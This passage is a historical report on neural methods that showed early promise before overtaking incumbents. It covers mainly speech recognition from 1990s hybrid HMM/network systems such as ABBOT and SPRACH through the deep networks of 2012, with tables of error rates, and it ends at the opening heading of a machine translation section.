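# Learned methods that looked poised to win decades before they did

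## What counts as a premature success, and how it is dated

A program that uses a learned method fits adjustable numbers to examples, while one that uses an engineered method follows rules or formulas that people wrote by hand. Neural networks, the learned method at the centre of this history, now give the best results in speech recognition, machine translation, Go and image recognition. Researchers in all four fields had striking results with them in the late 1980s or the 1990s, but the networks took roughly another fifteen to twenty-five years to displace the engineered and older statistical methods they had challenged.

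Speech recognition gives the plainest contrast. In late 1998, nine groups entered a test of automatic broadcast news transcription sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. SPRACH, a consortium with European research funding, entered a recognizer built on neural networks and finished seventh. *ICSI Broadcast News* (Ellis, 1998) lists its word error rate (substituted, inserted and omitted words as a share of the words spoken) on the first of two sets of recordings as 21.7 per cent, against 13.8 for the leader, the French laboratory LIMSI. Fourteen years later, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reported that networks of the same family beat the standard method on five large tasks whenever both had the same training data.

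### Incumbent, challenger, crossover, false start

The incumbent is the method that holds the best results on a task at a given date, and the challenger is the learned method compared with it. A challenger can replace one component of the incumbent and keep most of the system. In speech recognition, the incumbent in 1998 and just before 2012 was the same, a hidden Markov model (HMM) combined with Gaussian mixtures. An HMM is a statistical model of a sequence produced by unseen states, which here stand for pieces of speech sounds. The Gaussian mixtures, which are mixtures of bell curves, scored how well each short slice of sound fitted each state. The challenger kept the HMM and replaced the mixtures with a neural network. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) describe this as a "single change from the conventional architecture" in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, the SPRACH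 team's own account ("connectionist" is an older word for neural-network methods).

A crossover is the date from which the challenger beats the best incumbent on the incumbent's own test and keeps the lead. This definition excludes wins over weaker incumbents, wins on other tests, and temporary leads, which are all common reasons for declaring victory too soon.

The test has to be the incumbent's own, because inventors of a new method can usually find some task that suits it. Public evaluations are useful because an outside body picks the material. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, records that the US standards institute NIST used statistical selection procedures to choose two sets of recordings for the 1998 test, each nominally an hour and a half long.

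A learned method has to beat the best incumbent of that date, and this condition is harder to apply than it looks. On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, Hinton and colleagues report word error rates of 18.5 per cent for a neural recognizer and 27.4 per cent for a Gaussian-mixture system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. But a stronger incumbent, which used 2,000 hours of training speech, adapted to each speaker and made several passes over every recording, had an error rate of 18.6 per cent, almost the same as the network's. On another set of recordings, the network led that system by one point, 16.1 per cent to 17.1. The difference was clearer on Google's voice-input service, where the network's error rate was 12.3 per cent and that of the company's best existing system, trained on far more speech, was 16.0. So 2012 is a defensible date for the crossover in speech,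 though a reader who trusted only the Switchboard figures could reasonably call that year a draw.

The lead also has to last, partly because small leads may be noise. In the 1993 round of the US speech tests the main test set held 200 sentences from ten speakers, and three fast talkers among the ten produced unusually high error rates. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994), in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, found that the gap between the two best systems was not statistically significant, and they wanted larger test sets. (ARPA was DARPA's name at the time.)

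A false start is an early result that suggested a crossover a decade or more before it happened. "False" refers only to the timing, and the result itself may have been sound.

### Networks and how they learn

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, which for speech is a set of measurements from several neighbouring slices of sound. The top layer holds the answer, such as a probability for each possible speech state. Any layer between the two is a hidden layer. Each unit above the bottom layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by connection weights, adds the products and its own constant (the bias), and passes the total *x* through a curve such as the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which together are called the network's parameters.

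Training begins with small random weights. The program runs an example through the network and computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back to the input to find how quickly the loss would change with a slight change in each weight. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples.

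Stacking hidden layers lets a network build complicated features out of simple ones. Hinton and colleagues nearly isolate the effect of depth by comparing two networks on Switchboard, each with 45.1 million parameters and trained on the same speech. The word error rate was 25.7 per cent with one hidden layer and 19.6 per cent with seven. The deeper network also had a preliminary round of training, but they credit that with less than one point, so most of the difference probably comes from depth.

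A learning curve plots performance against training data, model size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). Robinson and colleagues on the SPRACH team drew an early one for neural speech recognition, which forecasters could have extended in 1998. They trained sixteen networks, one for each combination of four hidden-layer sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units) and four amounts of speech (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). Errors fell across the whole range so long as size and data grew together. The team then trained a network with 8,000 hidden units on 142 hours of speech, which took 21 days on special-purpose hardware. Combined with a second network, it reduced the word error rate on a half-hour development set from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent, though better training labels account for part of the gain. The enlarged network had about 2.5 million parameters,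 roughly an eighteenth of the number in the Switchboard networks of 2012.

Game programs divide the work between search and an evaluation function. Search generates the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those, and so on to some depth. The evaluation function, a formula or a network, scores how good the position at the end of each sequence of moves is for the side to move. The program works back from these scores to the current position, assuming that each player will choose their best move, and plays the move with the best resulting score. Traditional chess programs used a formula that counted pieces and added bonuses for features such as a safe king. Learned programs replace this formula with a network. How much this helps varies from game to game, because a fast, deep search can make up for a crude evaluation, and a program whose network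 evaluates better but runs more slowly may still lose.

### Three kinds of early promise

In speech recognition, neural networks looked promising because they helped produce systems that nearly matched the best. *Multiple State Context Dependent Phonetic Modeling with MLP*, an older paper that the research institute SRI put online in 2021, reports that SRI's recognizer, DECIPHER, achieved its best score on a DARPA benchmark called Resource Management by using a weighted mixture of a neural network's estimates and those of the ordinary HMM. The network had therefore improved the HMM system without beating it. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) describes ABBOT, a Cambridge recognizer that entered the 1993 tests alongside the leading HMM systems, including one from another group in the same department.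 Near parity is persuasive because the comparison is fair and the newer method has more obvious room to improve, but it can mislead because the established method keeps improving too. Hinton and colleagues later judged that networks with a single hidden layer had never gained enough to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures, and that their main practical use in those years was to supply the established systems with extra input features.

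Some successes were premature only as evidence about related tasks. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. The learned method took the lead in backgammon and kept it, but the inference that chess, Go and other games would soon follow was wrong. Similarly, neural networks were reading handwritten digits on bank cheques in the 1990s, but other methods dominated the recognition of objects in ordinary photographs until 2012.

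Early systems for translation and Go used designs that later succeeded, but they were tested only on reduced tasks or against weak opponents. In 1997 researchers in Spain trained networks to convert a sentence into an internal code and then into another language, which is roughly what the successful systems of 2014 did. Their vocabularies were tiny and their sentences came from narrow domains. A 1994 Go network learned on a nine-by-nine board instead of the full nineteen-by-nineteen, and beat a commercial program at a low playing level. Such results look prophetic now mainly because readers recognize the designs. They are little evidence of how close the methods were to the established ones, because nobody measured the gap.

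### The dates

| Case | Early result | Crossover | Gap in years | Where the date is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1993: neural hybrids enter the US tests beside the leading systems | 2012 | 19 | On Switchboard the network only about tied with an incumbent that had far more training data |
| Machine translation | 1997: encoder and decoder networks on small vocabularies | 2014 to 2016 | 17 to 19 | In 2014 a neural system beat a standard baseline but not the best incumbent; clear wins in open contests came by 2016 |
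| Backgammon | 1992: TD-Gammon | Early 1990s | None | An earlier network by Tesauro had already won a computer tournament in 1989 |
| Chess, as a sequel to backgammon | 1992: TD-Gammon | 2017 to 2020 | 25 to 28 | Critics disputed the conditions of AlphaZero's 2017 match with the leading program, Stockfish, which itself adopted a network in 2020 |
| Go | 1994: a network on the small board | 2015: AlphaGo | 21 | The date is firm, but AlphaGo also relied on tree search, which the incumbents used |
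| Image recognition | 1989 to 1998: handwritten digits | 2012: the ImageNet contest | 14 to 23 | The gap depends on which digit reader counts as the early result |

The starting dates are as questionable as the crossover dates. A historian who looks hard enough can nearly always find an earlier paper containing the basic idea of a successful method, which lengthens the gap. A stricter rule dates the start from the first measured result that could have led an informed observer at the time to expect a crossover. The speech and backgammon entries clearly meet this rule. The entries for translation and small-board Go meet it less clearly, because few people in 1994 or 1997 had reason to expect that those particular networks would soon overtake the leading systems. Without those two entries, the pattern of long delays still holds, but it rests on fewer cases.

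### Cases chosen by their outcome

These cases are famous because the methods eventually won, which limits what a forecaster can learn from them. A forecaster wants to know how often a promising early result leads to a crossover within, say, twenty years. The table shows how often methods that eventually won had a promising early result, and the two proportions can be very different. Suppose that five methods with early promise went on to win. The success rate would be one in two if the period produced ten methods with comparable promise, but one in twenty if it produced a hundred, and the five successes alone wouldn't show which was right.

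The 1993 speech tests include one of the missing cases. Besides the neural groups, a Boston University team entered with stochastic segment models, which score a whole stretch of sound at once, while an HMM scores it slice by slice. According to Pallett and colleagues, the team used them to re-rank candidate transcriptions from another laboratory's recognizer. Like the neural methods, segment models were an alternative to the standard HMM that worked with a leading system on a public benchmark. They never displaced the HMM, and they appear in no list of ideas that came too early.

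The gap lengths are distorted in a related way. A method that showed promise in 1990 and still has not won has no gap to enter in the table. The average of the recorded gaps therefore understates how long promising methods take to win, and it leaves out the possibility that a method never wins. Medical statisticians call this problem censoring, and they face it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

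A sounder sample would start from a past date, list every challenger with results of a given quality, and follow each one forward. Nobody appears to have assembled such a list for the 1990s. Methods with other outcomes are a partial substitute. Hidden Markov models took over speech recognition fairly soon after their first successes, while genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, has displaced little despite strong early claims. A few selected cases can still refute a universal claim. The seventh-place finish of 1998 is a counterexample to the claim, common in the 1990s, that a method that had fallen behind the leaders after ten years of effort was finished.

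## Speech recognition: neural networks in the 1990s and again in 2009 to 2012

The neural recognizer that finished seventh in 1998 and the ones that overtook the incumbent in 2012 share a basic design. Hervé Bourlard of Philips in Brussels and Nelson Morgan of the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley gave an early account of it around 1990 in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered neural network.

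### The incumbent

A recognizer of this period cut a recording into short overlapping slices, about a hundred a second, and reduced each slice to a vector *x* of a few dozen numbers describing how the sound's energy was spread over low and high frequencies. Given the whole sequence of vectors *X*, it looked for the most probable sequence of words *W*. Bayes' rule splits this probability into parts that developers can estimate separately:

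P(*W* | *X*) = P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*X*)

P(*X*) is the same for every candidate, so the recognizer leaves it out. P(*W*) comes from a language model, which in the 1990s was usually a table of how often each word followed each pair of words in a large body of text. The HMM supplies P(*X* | *W*), the probability of the sounds given the words.

A pronouncing dictionary spells each word as a string of phones (individual speech sounds), and each phone becomes one or more states of the HMM. At each slice, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, each with a transition probability. Each state *q* also has an emission probability p(*x* | *q*), which measures how well the vector *x* fits that piece of sound. The score of a path through the states is the product of all its transition and emission probabilities. The number of possible paths is enormous, but the Viterbi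 algorithm finds the best one with little computation. For each slice and each state, it keeps only the best path to that state and a pointer to the previous state. At the end of the recording, it follows the pointers back from the best final state.

In the incumbent, each state's emission probability came from its Gaussian mixture:

p(*x* | *q*) = Σ *c*ₖ N(*x*; *μ*ₖ, *σ*ₖ²)

Here *μ*ₖ is the centre of the *k*th bell curve, *σ*ₖ² its spread and *c*ₖ its weight. Training alternates between using the current model to assign each slice of the training speech to a state and refitting each state's curves to the slices assigned to it.

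This arrangement makes false assumptions about speech. It treats successive slices as independent once the state is known, and it fits each state to its own examples without regard to the other states that a listener might confuse with it. But it had important practical advantages in the 1990s. A *t* after an *s* sounds different from a *t* before an *r*, so developers gave each phone separate states for its neighbours, and pooled the contexts that were too rare to model alone. With more training speech, they could use more states and more curves. They could also adapt the finished system to a new speaker by using a little of that speaker's speech to estimate a linear transformation of the centres *μ*ₖ.

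### Putting a network inside the HMM

A network that learns to name the sound in each slice produces the wrong probability for an HMM. Its output estimates P(*q* | *x*), the probability of the state given the sound. If 30 per cent of the training slices that look like *x* carry the label *t*, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.3. The HMM needs p(*x* | *q*), the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects the two:

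P(*q* | *x*) / P(*q*) = p(*x* | *q*) / p(*x*)

P(*q*) is the prior, the share of all training slices labeled *q*. Dividing the network's output by the prior gives the right-hand side, known as the scaled likelihood. p(*x*) isn't needed because it is the same for every state at a given slice, so it multiplies every path's score by the same factor and cannot change which path scores highest.

Suppose that a common vowel makes up 12 per cent of the training slices and a rare consonant 2 per cent. For one slice, the network gives the vowel a probability of 0.6 and the consonant 0.3. Dividing each probability by the sound's frequency gives scaled likelihoods of 0.6/0.12 = 5 for the vowel and 0.3/0.02 = 15 for the consonant, so the acoustic evidence favours the consonant by three to one. The network gave the vowel a higher probability only because it is so common. The dictionary and the language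 model already account for how common each sound is. If they use the same frequencies, the HMM's products are 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 and 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, and the vowel wins by two to one, as it should. Without the division, the products would be 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 and 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the vowel would win by twelve to one because its frequency had been counted twice.

The double counting was a serious problem in practice. Bourlard and Morgan trained networks on 100 German sentences from one speaker and tested them on other sentences by the same speaker, with a vocabulary of 918 words. A network that saw one slice at a time had a recognition rate (100 per cent minus the word error rate) of 27.3 per cent when they used its outputs directly and 49.7 per cent when they divided them by the priors. For a network that saw nine slices at once, the division raised the rate from 40.9 to 51.9 per cent.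 It also slightly reduced the share of single slices that the network labelled correctly, so a developer who measured only that share would have rejected the division, even though it improved word recognition.

The ordinary HMM scored 52.6 per cent on the same sentences. A simpler network with no hidden layer scored 53.3, so the hidden layer didn't help with so little training speech. The larger gain came from better labels. Training a network requires the right state label for every slice of speech, and Bourlard and Morgan used the recognizer to produce these labels by finding the best path through the known words of each training sentence. They then retrained the network on the new labels and repeated the process. On all 200 test sentences, the network version now scored 65.3 per cent and the ordinary HMM 56.9. In a test on three speakers that started from a cruder alignment, the network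 version scored clearly higher than the HMM for two (59.7 to 54.4 and 51.9 to 47.4) and a tenth of a point higher for the third.

These wins were over a weak baseline. Both systems coded each slice as one of 132 standard patterns, without Gaussian mixtures, and used a single distribution for each phoneme regardless of its neighbours. The experiment showed that the method worked and that its errors were in the same range as those of an equally simple HMM, but not how it would compare with the best recognizers of 1990.

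It also exposed a problem with using a wide window of slices. The HMM multiplies together the scores of all slices in a path. If each score draws on nine slices, and the slices are independent, then the sound of every slice enters the product nine times. Bourlard and Morgan showed formally that this raises the likelihood to the ninth power, which makes it outweigh the transition probabilities. They had to lower the probability of leaving a word from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ to stop the recognizer inserting spurious words. Real slices are partly dependent, so the window does add information, but it helps word recognition less than the improvement on single slices suggests.

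In a later overview, *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard and Morgan explained why they still thought the exchange worthwhile. The network makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It learns to tell states apart, whereas each Gaussian mixture only describes its own state. All the states share the same hidden units, so the network needs far fewer parameters. They also found that replacing the mixtures in a simple recognizer, which used one model per phone regardless of its neighbours, reduced errors for about the same number of parameters. But developers of pure HMM systems also built recognizers with separate models for each context and many more parameters, and these could match or beat the simple hybrid.

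### ABBOT and the evaluations of 1993 to 1995

The Cambridge system ABBOT, which entered the US tests of November 1993, was the most successful hybrid of its time. It used a recurrent network, which feeds the values of its hidden units back in with the next slice. This gives the network a running summary of the speech so far, whereas Bourlard and Morgan's network received only a fixed window. ABBOT also delayed its output by four slices so that it could use a little of the speech that followed (Cook, Robinson and Christie, 1998, *Connectionist Acoustic Modelling in the ABBOT System*).

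A recurrent network's output depends on the order of the slices, so the Cambridge group trained one network on speech running forwards and another on the same speech running backwards, then averaged the logarithms of their outputs. On a British English test, the pair made 17 per cent fewer errors than a single network. This kind of averaging was one of the main improvements after the 1993 tests. Hochberg, Cook and colleagues say in *Connectionist Model Combination for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that it greatly enhanced the system.

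That British English test came from SQALE, a European project that tested recognizers in several languages around 1995. The project prescribed the training speech, the vocabulary and the language model, so that differences in the results came from the recognizers. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, records a comparison of four systems in four languages, with word error rates between 13 and 20 per cent under the strict conditions. According to Bourlard and Morgan, ABBOT did slightly better than any other leading European system and needed about a tenth of the processor time. Its acoustic models had several hundred thousand parameters, while its competitors' had millions.

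To an observer in 1995, this was strong evidence for neural networks. The network was slightly more accurate than good competing systems, and it was also smaller and faster. Two advocates of the method wrote the report, but the evaluation was not their own, and an outside project had set its conditions.

One reason for caution at the time was that the systems had little speech to learn from. The British English training set held 13.4 hours, from 92 speakers reading newspaper sentences in a quiet room. With so little data, an HMM cannot support many separate context states, and the network has a real advantage because it needs fewer parameters. Bourlard and Morgan themselves warned that the best pure HMMs were ahead on some tasks with a lot of training data, though these HMMs were often much more complicated. The amount of data available for US English was growing quickly.

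The Cambridge group had a partial answer in context-dependent outputs. Retraining a large recurrent network to recognize hundreds of phones in context would have cost too much, so they broke the probability into two factors:

P(context, phone | sound) = P(phone | sound) × P(context | phone, sound)

The existing network supplied the first factor. For the second, the group trained a small single-layer network for each phone, which took the recurrent network's internal state as its input. Cook and colleagues report that 465 context classes reduced the word error rate on the SQALE data by 11.7 per cent, to 15.8 per cent, and that adding networks with a different set of sound measurements reduced it further, to 13.8 per cent. Both figures date from after the evaluation, so neither is ABBOT's score in the contest. The small networks could use only what the main network had learned for telling phones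 apart, because their training could not change its internal state to make contexts easier to distinguish.

### The broadcast news test of 1998

The US programme moved from read newspaper sentences to recordings of radio and television, which included telephone interviews, background music and unprepared speech. ABBOT took part from the start. In *Transcription of Broadcast Television and Radio News*, Cook, Kershaw and colleagues called the 1996 task "extremely demanding" for the best systems of the day. For the 1998 test, the Cambridge group joined ICSI and Sheffield University in the SPRACH consortium. Their entry combined ABBOT's recurrent networks with a large new network from Berkeley.

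The Berkeley network used a different set of measurements of the sound, the modulation-filtered spectrogram, which its designers built to withstand echo and background noise. They chose it because its errors differed from those of the Cambridge networks. In tests of networks with 2,000 hidden units, the error rate was 36.7 per cent with the standard measurements and 39.4 per cent with the new ones. But when each network was combined with the recurrent networks, the new measurements gave the lower error rate, 29.9 per cent against 31.1. The final system averaged the outputs of its five networks in several groupings, ran three separate searches and chose each word by a vote among the three transcriptions.

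Even so, SPRACH came far behind the leading systems. On the first set of recordings, its error rate was 21.7 per cent, against LIMSI's 13.8. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) lists three other systems close to LIMSI on that set: HTK, the Gaussian-mixture system from the same Cambridge department, at 14.2 per cent, IBM at 14.5 and the US company BBN at 15.2. On the second set, SPRACH had 20.0 per cent, HTK 13.5 and IBM 12.4. Only SRI and a team from the Oregon Graduate Institute and the company Fonix had higher error rates than SPRACH on either set, and SRI's was higher by a few tenths of a point at most.

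Robinson and colleagues put SPRACH's error rate at "some 30% higher" than those of the best systems, but the official figures show a larger gap. SPRACH averaged about 20.9 per cent over the two sets, and Pallett and colleagues give the lowest overall rate as 13.5, so SPRACH made roughly 54 per cent more errors than the winner. The incumbent was also still improving. The lowest rate in the previous year's test was 16.2 per cent, so the leaders had cut their errors by about a sixth in twelve months.

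Efficiency had been one of the hybrid's main attractions, and the 1998 test included a contest for systems that took no more than ten times the length of the recording to process it. SPRACH had the highest error rate of the six entrants here too, 26.2 per cent on the first set against 16.8 for HTK. After the evaluation, the team reduced its error rate to 22.0 per cent with a faster search program. They also built a version that ran in real time on a 450-megahertz personal computer with an error rate of about 27 per cent, which was useful but much less accurate than the incumbent.

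Robinson and colleagues attributed much of the gap to the lack of any adaptation to individual speakers and recording conditions. The standard technique shifts the centres of the bell curves, which a network does not have. Methods for adapting networks existed but were less developed. *BN Recognition Systems*, notes on the 1998 workshop by the US university laboratory ISIP, shows that HTK relied heavily on adaptation, adjusting its models in five passes over the recordings. HTK also kept separate models for men and women, and its phone models took account of two neighbouring phones on each side. The Cambridge neural system in the same notes used one set of models for both sexes and took account of only one neighbour on each side, within the same word.

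Since HTK and the hybrid differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much of the gap was due to adaptation. An experiment at Berkeley gives some idea of what the hybrid was missing. Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, compared a single network of 4,000 hidden units with a pair of smaller networks, one trained on men and one on women, plus an automatic rule for choosing between the single network and the pair. The word error rate fell from 32.1 to 30.5 per cent. If the rule had always chosen the best network, the rate would have been 28.7 per cent. These gains are worthwhile but much smaller than the gap between the hybrid and the leading systems.

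### The size experiment

While preparing for the 1998 test, the Berkeley group asked whether their networks were too small. They and others had worried that a network with one output per phone could not make use of much more training speech, because it could not add states as the incumbent system did. The group answered the question by training sixteen networks, one for each combination of four hidden-layer sizes and four amounts of speech.

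In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) describe their design as deliberately simple. Each network had a single hidden layer, an input window of nine slices and 54 outputs, one for each phonetic category. The number of hidden units and the hours of training speech each varied eightfold, so one pass of the largest network through all the speech took 64 times as many weight adjustments as one pass of the smallest network through the smallest set. Across all combinations of network size and amount of speech, word error rates ranged from about 44 per cent down to nearly 32.

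Ellis and Morgan found gains from increasing network size and training data together. They also looked at how best to use a fixed amount of training time, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training slices. A large network trained on little speech has too few examples for its parameters, while a small one has too few parameters to learn all it could from a lot of speech. They found the best balance at about 25 training slices per parameter.

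The ratio fits the diagonal of the grid, where network size and training data doubled together. Each hidden unit had 117 connections from the input (nine slices of 13 numbers each) and 54 to the outputs, so a network with 4,000 hidden units had about 680,000 weights. At one slice every 16 milliseconds, 74 hours of speech is about 16.6 million slices, or 24 per weight. Halving both network size and training data leaves the ratio unchanged.

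For the evaluation the team followed the diagonal further, with the noise-resistant measurements in place of the standard ones. Ellis lists four stages, with word error rates for the network alone and for its combination with the recurrent networks:

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Version of the labels | Training time | Network alone (WER, %) | Combined (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | First | 4 days | 39.4 | 29.9 |
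| 2,000 | 37 | Second | 4 days | 38.6 | 30.4 |
| 4,000 | 74 | Second | 7 days | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| 8,000 | 142 | Fourth | 21 days | 31.6 | 26.8 |

These rates are higher than those in the finished system because the team used a hasty search to save time during development. From the second row to the fourth, size and data both grew roughly fourfold and the network's errors fell by 18 per cent. The last doubling lowered the error rate by 3.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the one before, but the labels had also gone through two more rounds of realignment by the time the team trained the last network. The first two rows differ only in the labels, and one round of relabelling lowered the error rate of the network alone by 0.8 of a point. It also made the combined system slightly worse, so even that effect was not dependable. With a similar allowance for the later relabelling, the last doubling helped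 less than the one before. Ellis and Morgan concluded that doubling the data and the system size gave diminishing returns for the largest systems.

The final run was near the limit of the group's computing capacity. Robinson and colleagues count about 10¹⁵ parameter updates over the 21 days, on special-purpose processors that ICSI had designed for training networks. The recurrent networks ran on a separate dedicated array of 28 signal-processing chips, whose memory limited them to 256 feedback units, or about 80,000 parameters. The 8,000-unit network had about 13 slices per parameter, rather than the 25 set by the earlier rule, because the new measurements gave each slice more numbers and so each hidden unit more weights.

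The experiment showed that neural recognizers could make use of more speech data than their critics, and even their designers, had expected. It left open whether enlarging one hidden layer was the best way to use more computation, because all sixteen networks and the final one had the same depth and the same 54 outputs.

### Networks as suppliers of features

After 1998, neural networks stayed in speech recognition mainly as additions to the established HMM systems. Bourlard and Morgan had already observed that averaging the probabilities from a hybrid with those from a pure HMM often gave better results than either alone, because the two made different mistakes.

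In *Tandem Connectionist Feature Extraction for Conventional HMM Systems*, Hynek Hermansky, Dan Ellis and Sangita Sharma (2000) trained a network to estimate phone probabilities as before, but used the estimates as input to an ordinary Gaussian-mixture system instead of as the HMM's emission scores. They took the logarithms of the network's outputs, applied a linear transformation to remove the correlations between them, and trained the Gaussian mixtures on the resulting numbers for each slice. On a test of spoken digits in noise, the combination made at least 35 per cent fewer errors than the baseline.

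The tandem arrangement removed the handicap of 1998. Because Gaussian mixtures again produced the final scores, developers could use all their established tools, including context states and speaker adaptation, and still benefit from the network's ability to tell sounds apart. Later versions took the features from a deliberately narrow hidden layer instead of the output. Tandem systems complicate the history of the crossover because learned networks improved recognizers throughout the 2000s, but as a component of Gaussian-mixture systems, so the gains appeared in public results as improvements to those systems.

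### Deep networks, 2009 to 2012

The revival started on TIMIT, a small collection of read US English sentences in which phoneticians had labelled every phone by hand. Researchers measure results on it by the phone error rate, which is the word error rate applied to phones. *Deep Belief Networks for Phone Recognition*, by Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton (2009), reported a rate of 23.0 per cent for a network with several hidden layers. The 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues lists earlier results of 24.4 per cent for a combination of classifiers, 25.6 for a Gaussian-mixture HMM and 26.1 for a recurrent network.

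The 2009 TIMIT result was not a crossover by this report's definition. The same review reports an error rate of 21.7 per cent for a Gaussian-mixture system trained with the refinements used in large commercial recognizers, which was lower than the 2009 network's. Deep networks then beat that system with 20.7 per cent, after their developers gave them less processed measurements of the sound. TIMIT also doesn't test word recognition and has only a few hours of training speech, and many ideas that had worked on it had not improved full recognizers.

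The new networks learned in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the program took one layer at a time and, without using any labels, adjusted its weights to make the training vectors probable under a statistical model. The values of that layer's units then served as the data for the next layer. In the second stage, the program added an output layer and trained the whole network with backpropagation. Researchers at the time thought pre-training was essential because backpropagation from random weights had worked poorly in networks with many layers.

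The step from phones to words came at Microsoft. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained the seven-layer network behind the Switchboard results. On the second set of telephone calls, where the network's word error rate was 16.1 per cent, a Gaussian-mixture system with the same training speech had 23.6. Set beside the SPRACH network, the design is recognizably the same, with the same division by the priors and the same HMM around it:

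| | Berkeley network, 1998 | Microsoft network, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Input window | 9 slices | 11 slices |
| Hidden layers | 1 of 8,000 units | 7 of 2,048 units |
| Outputs | 54 phonetic categories | 9,304 context-dependent states |
| Parameters | About 2.5 million | 45.1 million |
| Training speech | 142 hours | 309 hours |
| Training slices per parameter | About 13 | About 2.5 |

The number of parameters grew much faster than the amount of training speech, so the ratio of speech slices to parameters fell to a tenth of what Ellis and Morgan had recommended. Their figure held for shallow networks trained for a limited time, and it turned out to be a poor guide once faster graphics processors removed the time limit.

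Several ingredients changed at once between the two networks, and the Microsoft experiments make it possible to estimate their separate effects. Depth has the clearest one. Seide and his colleagues trained networks with layers of 2,048 units, both with pre-training and from random weights. Their word error rates on the second set of calls were:

| Hidden layers | With pre-training (WER, %) | From random weights (WER, %) |
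|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 17.4 |

Adding layers also adds parameters, which alone could explain part of the improvement. To check, the team widened a single hidden layer to about 16,000 units, giving that network about three and a half times as many parameters as the seven-layer one. Its error rate was 22.1 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for the pre-trained network with only two layers. Widening a single layer, which the Berkeley group had pushed to its limit in 1998, could bring little further improvement.

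The contribution of the thousands of output states is harder to isolate. Hinton and colleagues compare the seven-layer network with a shallow one, whose parameter count implies that it also had all 9,304 outputs. Its results therefore show what the new outputs could achieve without depth, given a wide window and 309 hours of speech. On the first set of calls, its error rate was 25.7 per cent, slightly better than the plain Gaussian-mixture system's 27.4 per cent but much worse than that of the adapted system trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Much of the shallow network's performance came from the wide window. With only one slice as input, its error rate was 29.4 per cent, worse than that of the plain Gaussian-mixture system.

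ABBOT's gain of 11.7 per cent from 465 context classes suggests that context-dependent outputs mattered, although only its added single-layer networks learned to distinguish contexts, whereas in 2011 the whole network did. The TIMIT networks improved on earlier results without context-dependent outputs. It therefore seems most likely that depth made the largest difference, and that the context states allowed it to improve word recognition.

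The new outputs also depended on the older Gaussian-mixture system, which supplied the 9,304 states and the first set of labels for the training slices. When the Microsoft team relabelled the speech with the network's help, as Bourlard and Morgan had done twenty years before, the error rate on the first set of calls fell from 19.6 to 18.6 per cent. Removing the two thirds of the weights closest to zero brought it to 18.5.

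The amount of training speech does not explain by itself where deep networks did best. For four of the large tasks in their review, Hinton and colleagues give results for both methods with the same speech:

| Task | Hours of speech | Gaussian mixtures (%) | Deep network (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentences with any error) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7 |
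| Switchboard, first set | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32 |
| YouTube recordings | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9 |

The deep networks' advantage does not rise steadily with the hours of training speech. The comparison is rough, because different laboratories built the systems and put different amounts of work into their Gaussian-mixture baselines. But deep networks beat those baselines with 24 or 50 hours of speech, less than the SPRACH team had in 1998, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole reason for the delay.

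Pre-training was not what earlier networks had lacked either. In the Microsoft experiments it improved results by 1.8 points with two hidden layers and only 0.3 with seven. On TIMIT, which has only a few hours of labelled speech, a six-layer network had a phone error rate of 22.4 per cent with pre-training and 23.4 without. Pre-training thus helped most where labels were scarce, and developers with hundreds of hours of labelled speech could do without it. They could also train a network with one hidden layer briefly on the labels, then add another layer and continue, which worked about as well as pre-training.

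Deep recognizers therefore did not have to wait for pre-training to be invented in the mid-2000s, though in 2009 it had looked as if they did. Backpropagation from random weights, which the Berkeley and Cambridge groups used every day, could train the seven-layer network to within a fraction of a point of the best result. But those groups could not have trained that particular network in 1998. One pass through 309 hours of speech with 45.1 million parameters takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ parameter updates, five times as many as the whole 21-day run, and would have kept ICSI's special processors busy for about three and a half months. A network with two or three narrower layers was within their reach, and the Microsoft results suggest that it would have beaten a single layer of the same total size.

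## Machine translation: the neural translators of 1997 and of 2014

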